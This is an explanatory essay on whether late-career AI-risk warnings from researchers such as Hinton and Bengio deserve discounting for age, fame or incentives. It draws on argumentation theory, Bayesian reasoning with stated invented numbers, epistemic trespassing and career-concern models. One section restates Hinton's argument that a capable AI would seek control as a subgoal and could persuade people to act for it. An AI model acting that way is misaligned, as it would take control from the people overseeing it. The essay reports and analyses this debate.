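# Should late-career warnings about AI from senior researchers be discounted for age, status or incentives?

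## Which senior researchers changed their position, and why critics discount them

Since 2023, several of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern artificial intelligence (AI) have warned publicly that the technology could do catastrophic harm. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who has worked since the 1970s on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, and said in many interviews that machines might soon become more intelligent than people and take control from them. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, began giving similar warnings in the same months. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with the French researcher Yann LeCun, who disagrees with both of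 them.

The warnings concern existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, comparably severe loss of human control or potential. Nobody can test such a claim in advance and few listeners can follow the technical argument, so much of the public dispute has been about the speakers. Critics say that the men giving the warnings are old, famous for something else, enjoying the attention, or unreliable because they changed their minds. Defenders answer that these men know firsthand how the systems work, that some of them no longer have an employer to please, and that speaking out damages the reputation of their own life's work.

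To discount a claim is to give it less weight because of the speaker's age, status or incentives than it would get from an otherwise equal speaker. Someone who rejects Hinton's argument because of a flaw in it is not discounting it in this sense, since they would reject the same argument from anyone.

A late-career reversal is a public change of position on a major question by a researcher whose reputation is already made. Because the definition depends on reputation, a scientist in his fifties can make one. An emeritus professor has retired from a university post but kept the title, and may or may not still do research. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, for example, Brown described Hinton as a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto who had been a vice president and engineering fellow at Google until that month. Hinton said in a 2024 oral-history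 interview for the University of Edinburgh that he had worked at Google half time for ten years.

### The five researchers

Three other researchers are often mentioned alongside Hinton and Bengio. Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds and formal systems. John Hopfield is a physicist who devised an early neural network that stores memories, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton. Andrew Barto worked with Richard Sutton to develop reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, and the two received the Turing Award in March 2025.

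| Researcher | First prominent warning | Age | Post at the time | Earlier public view | Later view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | 75 | Professor emeritus, Toronto; leaving Google | Machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years off, or more | They are close, and may take control |
| Yoshua Bengio | Spring 2023 | 59 | Professor and head of the Mila institute, Montreal | Human-level AI was perhaps 50 years off | Loss of control could come far sooner |
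| Douglas Hofstadter | Mid-2023 | 78 | Professor, Indiana University | Language programs understood nothing | Machines may soon eclipse people |
| John Hopfield | October 2024 | 91 | Professor emeritus, Princeton | Had said little in public about danger | Uneasy about systems nobody understands or controls |
| Andrew Barto | March 2025 | About 76 | Professor emeritus, Massachusetts | Had already written about hazards | Companies release software without proper testing |

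"Late-career" fits this group badly. Bengio was running a large laboratory when he changed his mind, and he went on to found LawZero, a nonprofit for building AI systems that are safe by default. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* dates its launch to June 2025, with $30 million in funding.

"Reversal" does not describe all five researchers either. Hofstadter's reversal is the clearest. In June 2022 he argued in *The Economist* that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had no idea what it was talking about. About a year later he told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim that newer systems had overturned some of his deepest beliefs about minds. Hopfield had no earlier reassurance to retract. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and spoke of his unease after the Nobel announcement the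 next year. Barto criticized engineering practice, a much milder warning than a forecast of extinction. He compared releasing untested software to millions of people with building a bridge and testing it by sending people across, and the 2018 edition of his textbook with Sutton had already discussed the dangers of reinforcement learning. So three of the five changed their minds, and the other two gave warnings without reversing an earlier position. The list also omits eminent researchers who looked at the same systems and did not change their views.

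### What Hinton says changed his mind

Hinton begins his explanation by comparing digital and biological intelligence. He had long assumed that computer models were weaker than the brain and that making them more like it would improve them. By early 2023 he had come to suspect that the models had the better design in some respects. One reason, he said in the talk that Brown reported, was that large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT, trained to predict text) have far fewer connections than a brain but contain perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person.

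His other, more important reason was that digital networks can be copied. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Two digital copies of a network have the same weights and behave identically. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2023 radio interview with Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker*, he asked the listener to imagine 10,000 copies, each reading different data. When one copy learns something, it shares the changes to its weights, and the others gain the knowledge without seeing the data. Fortune (2023) reported a similar comparison he made to the BBC, in which whatever one of 10,000 people learns, all of them automatically know. People cannot share knowledge this way because each brain is wired differently. A list of the connection strengths in one brain would be useless in another, so a physicist has to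 teach quantum mechanics slowly, in words. A digital network also outlasts its hardware, because the same weights will run on another machine.

The argument is only about how fast knowledge can accumulate, and it is strong on that point because engineers do copy and merge weights. It gives no reason to expect that a very knowledgeable machine would want to be in charge. Hinton makes a separate argument for that, based on subgoals. A useful system must be able to set intermediate goals for itself, as a traveller who wants to get home first has to reach an airport. More control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to seek it. He thought that cutting such a system off from the physical world would not help much, because it could persuade people to act for it. Hinton told WNYC Studios that nobody knows how to solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving machines goals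 that never lead them to take over. He claimed no credit for any of this and called himself "a latecomer" to the worry.

In 2023 Hinton mainly changed his mind about timing. TechPowerUp quotes him as saying he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Rothman said that in earlier decades Hinton's guess had been nearer a hundred years, which left plenty of time to solve the problem. Hinton had not doubted that machines would reach that point. He said so in a 2020 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, excerpted in Slashdot's *Deep Learning is Going To Be Able To Do Everything*, adding that it would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". Three years later he told the same magazine, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become smarter than people.

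The word "suddenly" overstates the change. Hinton believed both before and after 2023 that neural networks could match human intelligence, but he brought the date forward by decades and stopped assuming that the brain would keep its lead. This weakens the portrayal of him as an old man who renounced everything he stood for. It also means his defenders have to explain why someone who expected such machines all along gave so little public thought to controlling them. One possible answer is that he thought there was time, though that doesn't reflect well on him.

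Bengio gives a similar answer but is harder on himself. He told WNYC Studios that he and most of his colleagues had expected something like ChatGPT in 10 or 20 years and human-level intelligence in maybe 50, and that people are more comfortable not dwelling on the dangers of the subject they work on. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he had a "visceral" reaction, according to Time, and needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust. He later wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore that his research could serve harmful ends as well as good ones.

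Press accounts made Hinton's and Bengio's changes of position more dramatic than the two men did. Fortune reported that Hinton resigned from Google specifically to share his concerns. In the University of Edinburgh interview, he said he left "because I was old" and used the occasion to warn about AI. He focused on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as science fiction. Fortune also reported that he regretted his life's work, but Rothman, who had spent a good deal of time with him, said that he did not. The BBC reported in May 2023 that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio replied in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had never said so to anyone. The dramatic versions suit both sides, since defenders can point to a sacrifice and critics to an emotional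 collapse. At least for Hinton, the record supports a more ordinary account, in which he retired at a normal age and then said what he thought.

### What LeCun and Huang object to

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and now has his own company, AMI Labs in Paris. In a May 2026 interview on the technology podcast Unsupervised Learning, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), whose full title ends with "Why Hinton is Wrong", he discussed why his views had diverged from Hinton's and Bengio's. His main thesis is that large language models may be useful products but are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, because they cannot predict the consequences of their actions, plan, or model the untidy physical world.

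If LeCun is right, Hinton's new timing loses its main support, because the performance of language models led him to bring the date forward. But their disagreement is about machines. Listeners who agree with LeCun can doubt Hinton's timing without discounting him for his age or fame, and LeCun's argument doesn't help anyone else decide whether to discount him on those grounds. In the same interview, LeCun also called language models intrinsically unsafe.

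Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, criticized both Hinton and his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of disaster. The *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about the estimate in September 2026. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Huang's reply that the figure was "not grounded on science" and his remark, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Huang called the track record of people who predict doom horrible and said that such talk itself does harm, for instance by frightening young people away from college. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) adds that Huang said he would tell Hinton it was irresponsible to say such things, and that he cited Hinton's earlier advice to stop training radiologists as a prediction that had proved wrong.

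Hinton and Huang disagree less about the 10 percent estimate than their exchange suggests. Scribner notes that Hinton had told CNN the month before that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess". According to Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Hinton replied to Huang on the same network that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before, so Huang's confidence is misplaced too. He also pointed to Nvidia's commercial interest in rapid development. Both men therefore accept that the 10 percent estimate is not based on a study. Huang concludes that Hinton should keep it to himself, while Hinton concludes that people should not ignore a danger just because nobody can measure it.

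Hinton has the stronger argument in that exchange, because Huang makes forecasts too. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes Huang as saying "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. Geo.tv reports that he put the chance of extinction by 2030 at virtually nothing, which is a much more modest claim because it has a date. But research doesn't establish a 0% chance any more than it establishes a 10% chance. Huang is also less complacent about the companies than his tone implies. He told Klein that laboratories that cannot contain their experiments should shut down, and he supported outside safety auditors.

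### Four complaints that run together

Critics usually discount Hinton as an old, famous man who likes being interviewed and has changed his position. This description combines four complaints, which rest on different evidence and apply to different people. For each complaint, there is also an opposing reason to give the same speaker more weight.

Age is the bluntest of these objections. If judgment declines with age, a warning at 75 or 91 deserves less trust than the same warning at 50. Huang does not raise this objection in the remarks that Scribner quotes, and Hinton said "because I was old" to explain why he gave up a job, not to concede that his thinking had declined. Age also brings experience, and Hinton's is unusual. When he arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972, nearly everyone told him that neural networks were a waste of time. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins,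 kept trying to persuade him that the approach was nonsense. Hinton kept asking for another six months, and the field took decades to come round. Someone with that history knows how a confident consensus can form without anyone checking the evidence. He may also have learned to trust himself too readily when others disagree, and it is hard to tell from the outside which lesson he took. The objection does not apply to Bengio, who said much the same thing at 59, so a reader who dismissed Hinton because of his age would still have to deal with most of the warning.

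The software engineer Bryan Cantrill defends the complaint about misplaced fame more fully in *Fool's Expertise* (2026), a post on his blog, The Observation Deck. He accuses Hinton of what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, which means relying on expertise in one field to pass judgment in another where one lacks it. Cantrill argues that Hinton was wrong about radiology because he did not know what radiologists do all day, which includes much more than reading images. The problem is worse for predictions of catastrophe, on his account, because a catastrophe results from a long chain of causes in different domains, and understanding one link does not mean understanding the chain. American air-crash investigators send teams from many specialities for that reason. By the same argument, anyone who fears that AI will help to make a new pathogen should ask people who work on viruses.

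This is a good argument about part of the warning. Hinton has no special standing on how hard it is to make a pathogen or to get past the safeguards on nuclear weapons. But his deep technical knowledge counts in his favour on whether neural networks will surpass human intelligence and whether copies can pool what they learn, because those questions fall within his own subject. Cantrill recommends a report from the research organisation RAND as the sober alternative, but the passage he quotes shows that it addresses a different question. RAND asked what capabilities a machine would need in order to cause extinction, while Hinton's claim is about what capabilities machines will have. RAND consulted specialists on nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change, and deliberately left out AI experts to avoid predicting how AI would develop. The two questions need different expertise, so neither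 Hinton nor the report can replace the other. Speakers on this subject seldom volunteer the limits of their expertise, but Bengio opens *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by saying that he is not an ethics expert.

Complaints about motive tend to blur attention incentives with commercial advantage. An attention incentive is a reward in publicity, invitations, fees or influence for saying something striking. Critics in the industry more often allege commercial advantage. In the article by Hong, Huang attributes "ulterior reasons" to the leaders of AI companies, and Scribner reports his suggestion that some of the talk serves to drum up business for cybersecurity firms. Neither charge applies easily to a retired academic with no such product to sell, but the attention incentive might. Hinton says he has been talking to the media a great deal since he left Google.

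But Hinton has no employer to constrain what he says. According to TechPowerUp, he told the BBC that his praise of Google would be more credible once he no longer worked there. It would be inconsistent to accept that reasoning for his praise but not for his warnings. Bengio has less of this freedom because he needs to fund an organisation whose purpose assumes that the danger is real. What each man stands to gain or lose depends on his particular circumstances, which the label "AI godfather" doesn't describe.

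Critics also treat the reversal itself as a reason for doubt, since a scientist who was wrong about his own field for most of his career may be no more reliable now. The reversal may instead show a willingness to admit error, which many eminent people lack. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised Hinton's claims about neural networks for years, leans towards this more generous view in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, a line-by-line rebuttal of a television appearance. He thinks Hinton is wrong about some of the science but right about what is at stake, and credits him with bravery for speaking out. On radiology, Hinton has also admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*.

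How much weight a change of mind deserves depends largely on what prompted it. If it came from a private mood, others have nothing to check. Bengio cites a product that anyone could try, and Hinton cites an engineering claim about copying that other specialists can dispute, so their reasons can be examined without judging the men themselves. Discounting everyone who reverses a position would also be a poor way to choose experts, because it would favour those who never revise their views.

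Hinton has admitted errors in both directions. He expected machines to displace people in radiology sooner than they did, and he now thinks that for decades he overestimated how long general intelligence would take. A critic can fairly call that a weak record on dates, but Hinton has not always erred towards alarm.

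## How much a speaker's age, status or motive should change what a listener believes

Logicians call dismissing a claim because of who makes it an ad hominem argument, from the Latin for "to the person". Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, lists the kinds that introductory textbooks treat as fallacies. The abusive kind consists of pointing out a fault of character or intellect, the circumstantial kind of alleging a selfish motive or a dogmatic bias, and *tu quoque* ("you too") of accusing a critic of having done what he criticizes. Calling Hinton too old to think straight is abusive in this sense, saying that he enjoys the attention is circumstantial, and reminding him that he built the technology himself is *tu quoque*.

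Discounting a claim because of the speaker's age, status or motive is only sometimes a fallacy. It is one when the speaker offers an argument that listeners can assess for themselves. Hinton's argument about copied networks would be just as good or bad if a 22-year-old student made it. But when Hinton says that he finds the danger serious, and a listener can't check his reasons, the listener has to take his word for it. His record, his motives and perhaps his age are then evidence about how far to rely on him.

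The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued the patterns of everyday argument and gave each a set of questions for testing it. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010) distinguished personal attacks by whether the critic concludes that the claim should be rejected outright or only that its author should count for less in the total evidence. He also asked whether evidence supports the charge and whether character is relevant to the dispute.

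In one of his examples, a parent tells a child not to smoke because it is unhealthy, and the child replies that the parent smokes. It would be a fallacy for the child to conclude that the health argument is worthless, since damage to the parent's own lungs might be evidence for it. But the child can fairly doubt the parent's sincerity, and the parent can respond by explaining that nicotine is addictive and that she has tried to stop. Hinton is in much the same position when someone reminds him that he spent his life building neural networks. He can reply that he thought the danger was decades away, which answers the charge of hypocrisy but leaves open whether his current view is right.

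*On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014), a later paper on expert opinion, uses a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock. Suppose an object looks red, and the viewer then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The object may still be red, because red things also look red in red light, but its appearance is now a weaker reason to think so. A motive for warning works like the lamp. A listener who discovers that Hinton likes being interviewed has less reason to rely on his warning, but no new reason to think that AI is safe. People sometimes draw that stronger conclusion anyway. *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* (Yap) argues that biases can make an irrelevant personal attack seem effective even to people who recognize that it is irrelevant.

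### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a novice who cannot judge a subject for herself might choose between two experts. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including degrees and prizes), their interests and biases, and their track records. Status falls under appraisals of competence, and motive under interests and biases. Age is not on the list, but it could matter indirectly, for instance if older scientists have worse track records. Even then, a listener who knows how well a particular scientist has judged in recent years learns little more from his age.

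Arguments help a novice less than one might expect, because many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. Even a premise that is easy to understand, such as that two copies of a network behave identically, can be one that most people have to take on trust. Goldman thought a novice could still learn something by watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. He warned against judging experts by quickness and polish, which skilled debaters and coached witnesses can acquire without knowing the subject. This is a serious problem for AI warnings, because most people hear them in short interviews. A novice could count Hinton's reply to Huang about the 10 percent figure slightly in Hinton's favour, though a single exchange through journalists gives a novice less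 to judge by than a debate would.

A prize is an appraisal by other specialists. Goldman assumed that authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts they consider basic, so a credential is the strongest evidence of expertise on questions the judges understood. Hinton's prizes are therefore better evidence of his judgment about neural networks than about what governments, companies and criminals will do with them. LeCun has the same Turing Award, so it doesn't help a listener decide which of them to believe.

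Goldman suggested that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. This raises the problem of how a novice who cannot judge the subject can tell which of the expert's past answers were right. His solution was that novices can check some statements later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens.

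Some parts of an AI warning, such as a forecast about radiologists, can be checked within years. A warning of extinction can never be usefully checked, because nobody could act on its confirmation and ten safe years would not refute a claim of 10 percent. Goldman added that a record is most impressive when a question has many possible answers, as when engineers had to find a sequence of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon. "Will AI end in disaster?" has only two, so if opinion divides evenly, half the people who guess will be able to claim afterwards that they knew. A listener therefore has to judge Hinton, Bengio or LeCun by their records on related questions, and decide how closely related those questions are.

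On interests, Goldman cited a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not by itself prove distortion, because companies may sponsor research on the drugs they have most reason to trust. But it is large enough that a sensible reader would want to know who sponsored a report. Goldman worried more about biases that affect an entire field, because the other experts a novice might consult would share them. He gave the example of researchers who habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding. Financial incentives could similarly lead people who study AI risk to overstate the danger and people who sell AI to overstate its safety.

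### What a motive does to a warning

To decide how large a discount should be, a listener needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the speaker's statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. She updates her belief by multiplying the odds she already gave the claim by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves her belief unchanged.

The numbers in this example are invented. A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. When the expert warns, the listener multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3. The odds become 3 to 9, so the listener's belief rises to 25%.

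Now suppose the expert enjoys publicity, and there is a 50% chance that he would warn regardless of the evidence. If the danger is real, he warns with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8. If it is not real, the probability is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6. The ratio falls to 4/3, a severe discount, and the same warning raises belief only from 10% to about 13%.

The warning still raises the listener's belief. Even if the expert were certain to warn whether or not the danger was real, the ratio would be 1 and the listener would stay at 10%. A warning can count as evidence of safety only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no danger than when there is. A company might do this if it called a harmless product dangerous to make it sound powerful and kept quiet about the dangerous ones. But a critic would have to show that the speaker behaves like that, and showing that the speaker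 likes attention is not enough.

A motive to keep quiet makes a researcher's silence less informative but doesn't weaken his warnings. Suppose his employer dislikes alarm, so half the time he stays silent regardless of what he believes. He warns with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not, so a warning is still three times as likely if the danger is real. Silence from a disinterested expert would have lowered the listener's belief in the danger from 10% to about 5%, while his silence lowers it only to 8%. Anyone who discounts Hinton's warnings because he may want publicity should apply the same calculation to reassurances from people who sell AI or the chips it runs on. How strong these motives are at 40 and at 75 depends on what a researcher stands to lose by speaking out at each age.

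Age itself, if it does any harm, would probably work differently, by making an expert worse at telling danger from safety. Suppose an older expert warns with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not. The ratio is 5/3, and a warning raises the listener's belief to about 16%. To justify that discount, a critic needs evidence that judgment on such questions declines with age, and by how much, because the result depends on the probabilities assumed.

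The starting ratio of 3 may be too high. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts judging under uncertainty do not do significantly better than novices and are vulnerable to much the same biases. If he is right, every ratio here should be nearer to 1. Walton objected that Mizrahi tests only the simplest form of the argument from expert opinion, in which an expert asserts something and the listener accepts it, and leaves out the further premises that a careful listener would examine. Either way, Mizrahi's argument gives no reason to discount only the old or only the worried, since it also applies to Huang and LeCun.

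### Whether two warnings count twice

A second expert, with the same invented probabilities, also gives a warning. If the two experts reached their views independently, the listener multiplies the ratios. Three times three is 9, so the odds become 9 to 9, and the two warnings together raise belief from 10% to 50%. If the second expert merely repeats the first, belief stays at 25%.

Goldman proved that the likelihood ratio for two warnings is the ratio for the first multiplied by the ratio for the second *given that the first expert has already warned*. If the second expert follows the first blindly, he is certain to agree whether the warning is true or false, so the second ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The same holds for someone who repeats the first expert's opinion only 80% or 40% of the time, if he is equally likely to repeat it when it is true and when it is false. Goldman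 calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and even a thousand of them would add no evidence to the first expert's warning.

If there is a 50% chance that the second expert is only following the first, and he otherwise judges for himself, the ratio for his warning is 4/3 and the listener's belief ends at about 31%. The ratio is the same for the publicity-seeker because each expert has a 50% chance of warning for a reason unrelated to whether the danger is real.

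| What the listener hears (all numbers invented) | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disinterested expert warns | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 25% |
| One expert warns who had a 50% chance of warning regardless | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4/3 | 13% |
| One expert with poorer judgment warns | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5/3 | 16% |
| Two independent experts warn | 0.36 | 0.04 | 9 | 50% |
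| One expert warns and a second echoes him | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 25% |
| Two warn, with a 50% chance that the second only followed | 0.48 | 0.12 | 4 | 31% |

Goldman describes two ways a second expert's opinion can add something to the first. The second expert may have reached it by a separate route, such as his own experiment, or he may have checked the first expert's reasons for flaws the first had missed and found none that held up. Hinton talks mostly about copying, and Bengio about abilities that arrived decades before he expected them, so neither seems to be merely repeating the other.

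Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are far from independent. The same few language models prompted both men to speak, in the same months, after careers spent on the same approach to AI. If LeCun is right that fluent language is a poor guide to intelligence, both made the same mistake for the same reason. Outsiders also cannot know how much each persuaded the other in private. Bengio's warning should add some weight to Hinton's, but treating them as two separate discoveries counts part of the evidence twice.

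She should also ask how the warnings reached her. In the invented example, one expert in five warns even when there is no danger. If reporters ask ten independent experts in search of one who is alarmed, they will find at least one 89% of the time when there is no danger and almost always when there is. Learning that "a leading expert has warned" then raises her belief in the danger only from 10% to 11%. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases people hear about are not typical.

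One protection is to choose the experts before hearing what they think. The winners of the 2018 Turing Award are a fair group because the prize came years before the warnings. Hinton and Bengio warned about AI, but LeCun did not. If the three are treated as independent, belief would go to 33% with the invented numbers. With an even chance that Bengio just followed Hinton, it would be only 18%. LeCun's dissent makes a large difference, and people who cite the other two as "the godfathers of AI" often leave it out.

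### When the argument is open to inspection

All these calculations assume that the listener has only the experts' word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and the dangers of AI, argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that their standing matters much less once she can examine their reasons. He imagined a famous geologist and a delinquent boy of fourteen who each make a surprising claim about rocks. On their word alone, anyone would believe the geologist. But if both give equally good and full technical arguments, with references that check out, to a listener who can follow them, the geologist's advantage almost disappears. Learning that two speakers have equal credentials, however, does not remove the difference between a claim backed by a good argument and one backed by a bad argument.

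If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, but someone who already has the arguments no longer needs that evidence. In symbols, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument). Yudkowsky compared this to a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. Knowing that it is night makes it somewhat more likely that the path is slippery, but adds no information once someone knows the sprinkler is on.

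The same reasoning applies to Hinton's age and motives. They are evidence about whether he had good reasons, but they hardly matter to anyone who can fully evaluate those reasons. A specialist who objects to his argument about shared weights by mentioning his age adds nothing useful to the discussion.

Most listeners are not specialists, and Yudkowsky conceded that even specialists never quite stop relying on authority. An experienced expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out. Some steps in an argument also depend on intuition that takes decades to acquire. Both points apply strongly to AI. Hinton's sense of what neural networks will be able to do comes from fifty years of working with them, and he cannot convey it in an interview.

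The practical approach is to judge each claim in the warning separately. Programmers can confirm that digital networks can be copied exactly. Readers without technical knowledge can test the claim that more control is useful for almost any goal by looking for exceptions. They cannot check how soon machines will surpass people or whether training can reliably give machines safe goals, and specialists disagree about both. Readers have to judge the experts on those two questions, so discounting for age, status or motive is reasonable there. Critics who discount the whole warning for these reasons also discount claims that could be checked directly.

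### Whether anyone is an expert on the consequences of AI

Cantrill complains that Hinton strays outside his field, a problem that *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) examines more fully. Ballantyne says an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser lacks one or both and passes judgment anyway. His leading example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested the claim and found no such effect, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless work.

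Pauling was plainly outside his field. Ballantyne thinks a subtler kind of trespassing is much more common. It happens with what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. One he mentions is what killed the dinosaurs, which involves fossils, rocks, climate and oceans. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is also a hybridized question. It depends on how neural networks learn, but also on how companies compete, how governments respond, how well people can defend computer systems and how hard it is to make a weapon.

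Ballantyne argues that experts who know they are trespassing on other fields have reason to be less confident unless they have a defence. One defence is that the other fields have nothing relevant to contribute, but Hinton could hardly say that about virology or politics. Another is that the evidence from the expert's own field settles the matter, but Hinton has described estimates like his as a wild guess. The remaining defence is that the expert's skills carry over, which Ballantyne expects to be among the most popular and examines at length.

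The research he reviews is mostly discouraging. In one study, historians and high-school students tried to reconstruct the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, followed by historians of other subjects and then the students, so skill carried over to a neighbouring subject with some loss. In another study, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship held 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, applying a method from their arithmetic lessons to a problem that only looked like arithmetic.

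Both results have parallels in Hinton's case. He is probably a better guide than a layman to how a learning system might behave unexpectedly, because that is close to his own work. His forecast about radiologists was more like the schoolchildren's answers. Predicting how a whole society will respond to intelligent machines is further from his work than radiology was.

There are two objections to drawing the boundaries strictly. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but that they must also know when and to whom to defer. By that standard, Hinton did badly when he made the radiology forecast and better when he later admitted his mistake. The second objection is about who gets to define the boundaries, and comes from *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on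 the blog Noahpinion. People already inside a field have an interest in keeping others out, and they can be wrong together, as Hinton's early critics in Edinburgh were about neural networks.

By Ballantyne's definition, probably nobody is an expert on what AI will do to the world. An economist lacks the computer science, a computer scientist lacks the virology, and Huang's experience of running a chip company covers no more of the question than Hinton's laboratory work did. Ballantyne concedes that people must trespass to answer most important questions, but suggests that they should never do it alone. A researcher can test his answer on colleagues from the other relevant fields. He can also make a conditional claim, such as that *if* companies build machines with these abilities and goals, people will struggle to control them, and let others judge whether companies will build them.

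Hinton's warning is strongest in that conditional form, which depends mainly on what he knows about networks. A single probability of disaster is the weakest form of his warning because it includes his guesses about subjects outside his field. Huang's estimate of 0 percent has the same weakness.

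## What models of reputation predict about experts near the end of a career

A researcher who criticizes her own industry at 40 may lose grants, job offers and invitations for another 25 years, while at 75 she has much less to lose. Wanting a good reputation for the sake of future jobs, grants or fees affects what people do and say now. Economists call this effect career concerns and have built mathematical models of it since the 1980s. Each model predicts what an expert would do if she wanted an audience to think well of her. The models leave out most of what motivates real people, and their predictions conflict, but they make clear what a critic or defender of a retired scientist has to assume.

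### Why reputation matters most at the start

The standard model comes from the economist Bengt Holmstrom. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) describes a manager whose exact talent nobody knows, including the manager himself. Each year employers see what he produces, which is the sum of his talent, effort and luck, but they cannot see his effort. They pay him in advance according to what they expect him to produce, so a good year can raise only his later pay, by raising their estimate of his talent.

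He therefore works hard to look talented. The employers know this and subtract the effort they expect, so he doesn't fool them. But if he slackened, they would still subtract the usual amount and conclude that he was less able than they had thought, a position Holmstrom compared to a rat race.

The pressure weakens as evidence accumulates, because employers average each new result with everything they have already seen. Suppose one year's result is as informative as everything they knew at the outset. The first result gets a weight of one half in their estimate, and the thirtieth a weight of 1/31, or about 3%. By that time another good or bad year hardly changes the estimate, and the manager's effort falls towards zero.

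A scientist's equivalent of effort might be the care she takes in checking a claim before making it in public. If so, Holmstrom's basic model, in which managers never retire, implies that a scientist with a settled reputation has less reason to be careful, even if she is decades from retirement.

Holmstrom also considered a manager whose talent drifts at random from year to year. Employers can never finish learning how able he is, so he has to keep proving himself, and his effort settles at a steady level instead of vanishing. This version fits an ageing scientist rather well. If colleagues suspect that his judgment has declined, they learn about it from each new statement he makes, and a foolish one would damage his reputation. Their suspicion gives him a reason to be careful that he would lack if they trusted his record.

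Holmstrom had little data. He cited a 1981 study by Medoff and Abraham that suggested younger workers were more productive than older ones in the same kind of job, but he did not think its evidence was overwhelmingly strong. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in Holmstrom's model and found that its results stayed qualitatively the same.

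### Copying other experts, or standing out from them

In Holmstrom's model, employers judge one manager on his own results. Experts usually speak after other experts have spoken, and in 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed why this can lead to herding, where people repeat an earlier opinion instead of reporting their own information. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes their model. Two experts announce, one after the other, whether a project deserves investment. An able expert has useful but imperfect information about the project, a poor one has only noise, and neither expert knows which kind he is. Two able experts always receive the same information. After both have spoken, an evaluator learns how the project turned out and judges them.

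The second expert may keep his information to himself if it contradicts the advice he has just heard. If he discloses it, the evaluator can infer that the two experts are not both able. If he repeats the advice and it turns out badly, he shares the blame, because the same information could have misled two able experts. Valsecchi reports that Ottaviani and Sørensen later found such herding even in a model where able experts receive independent information.

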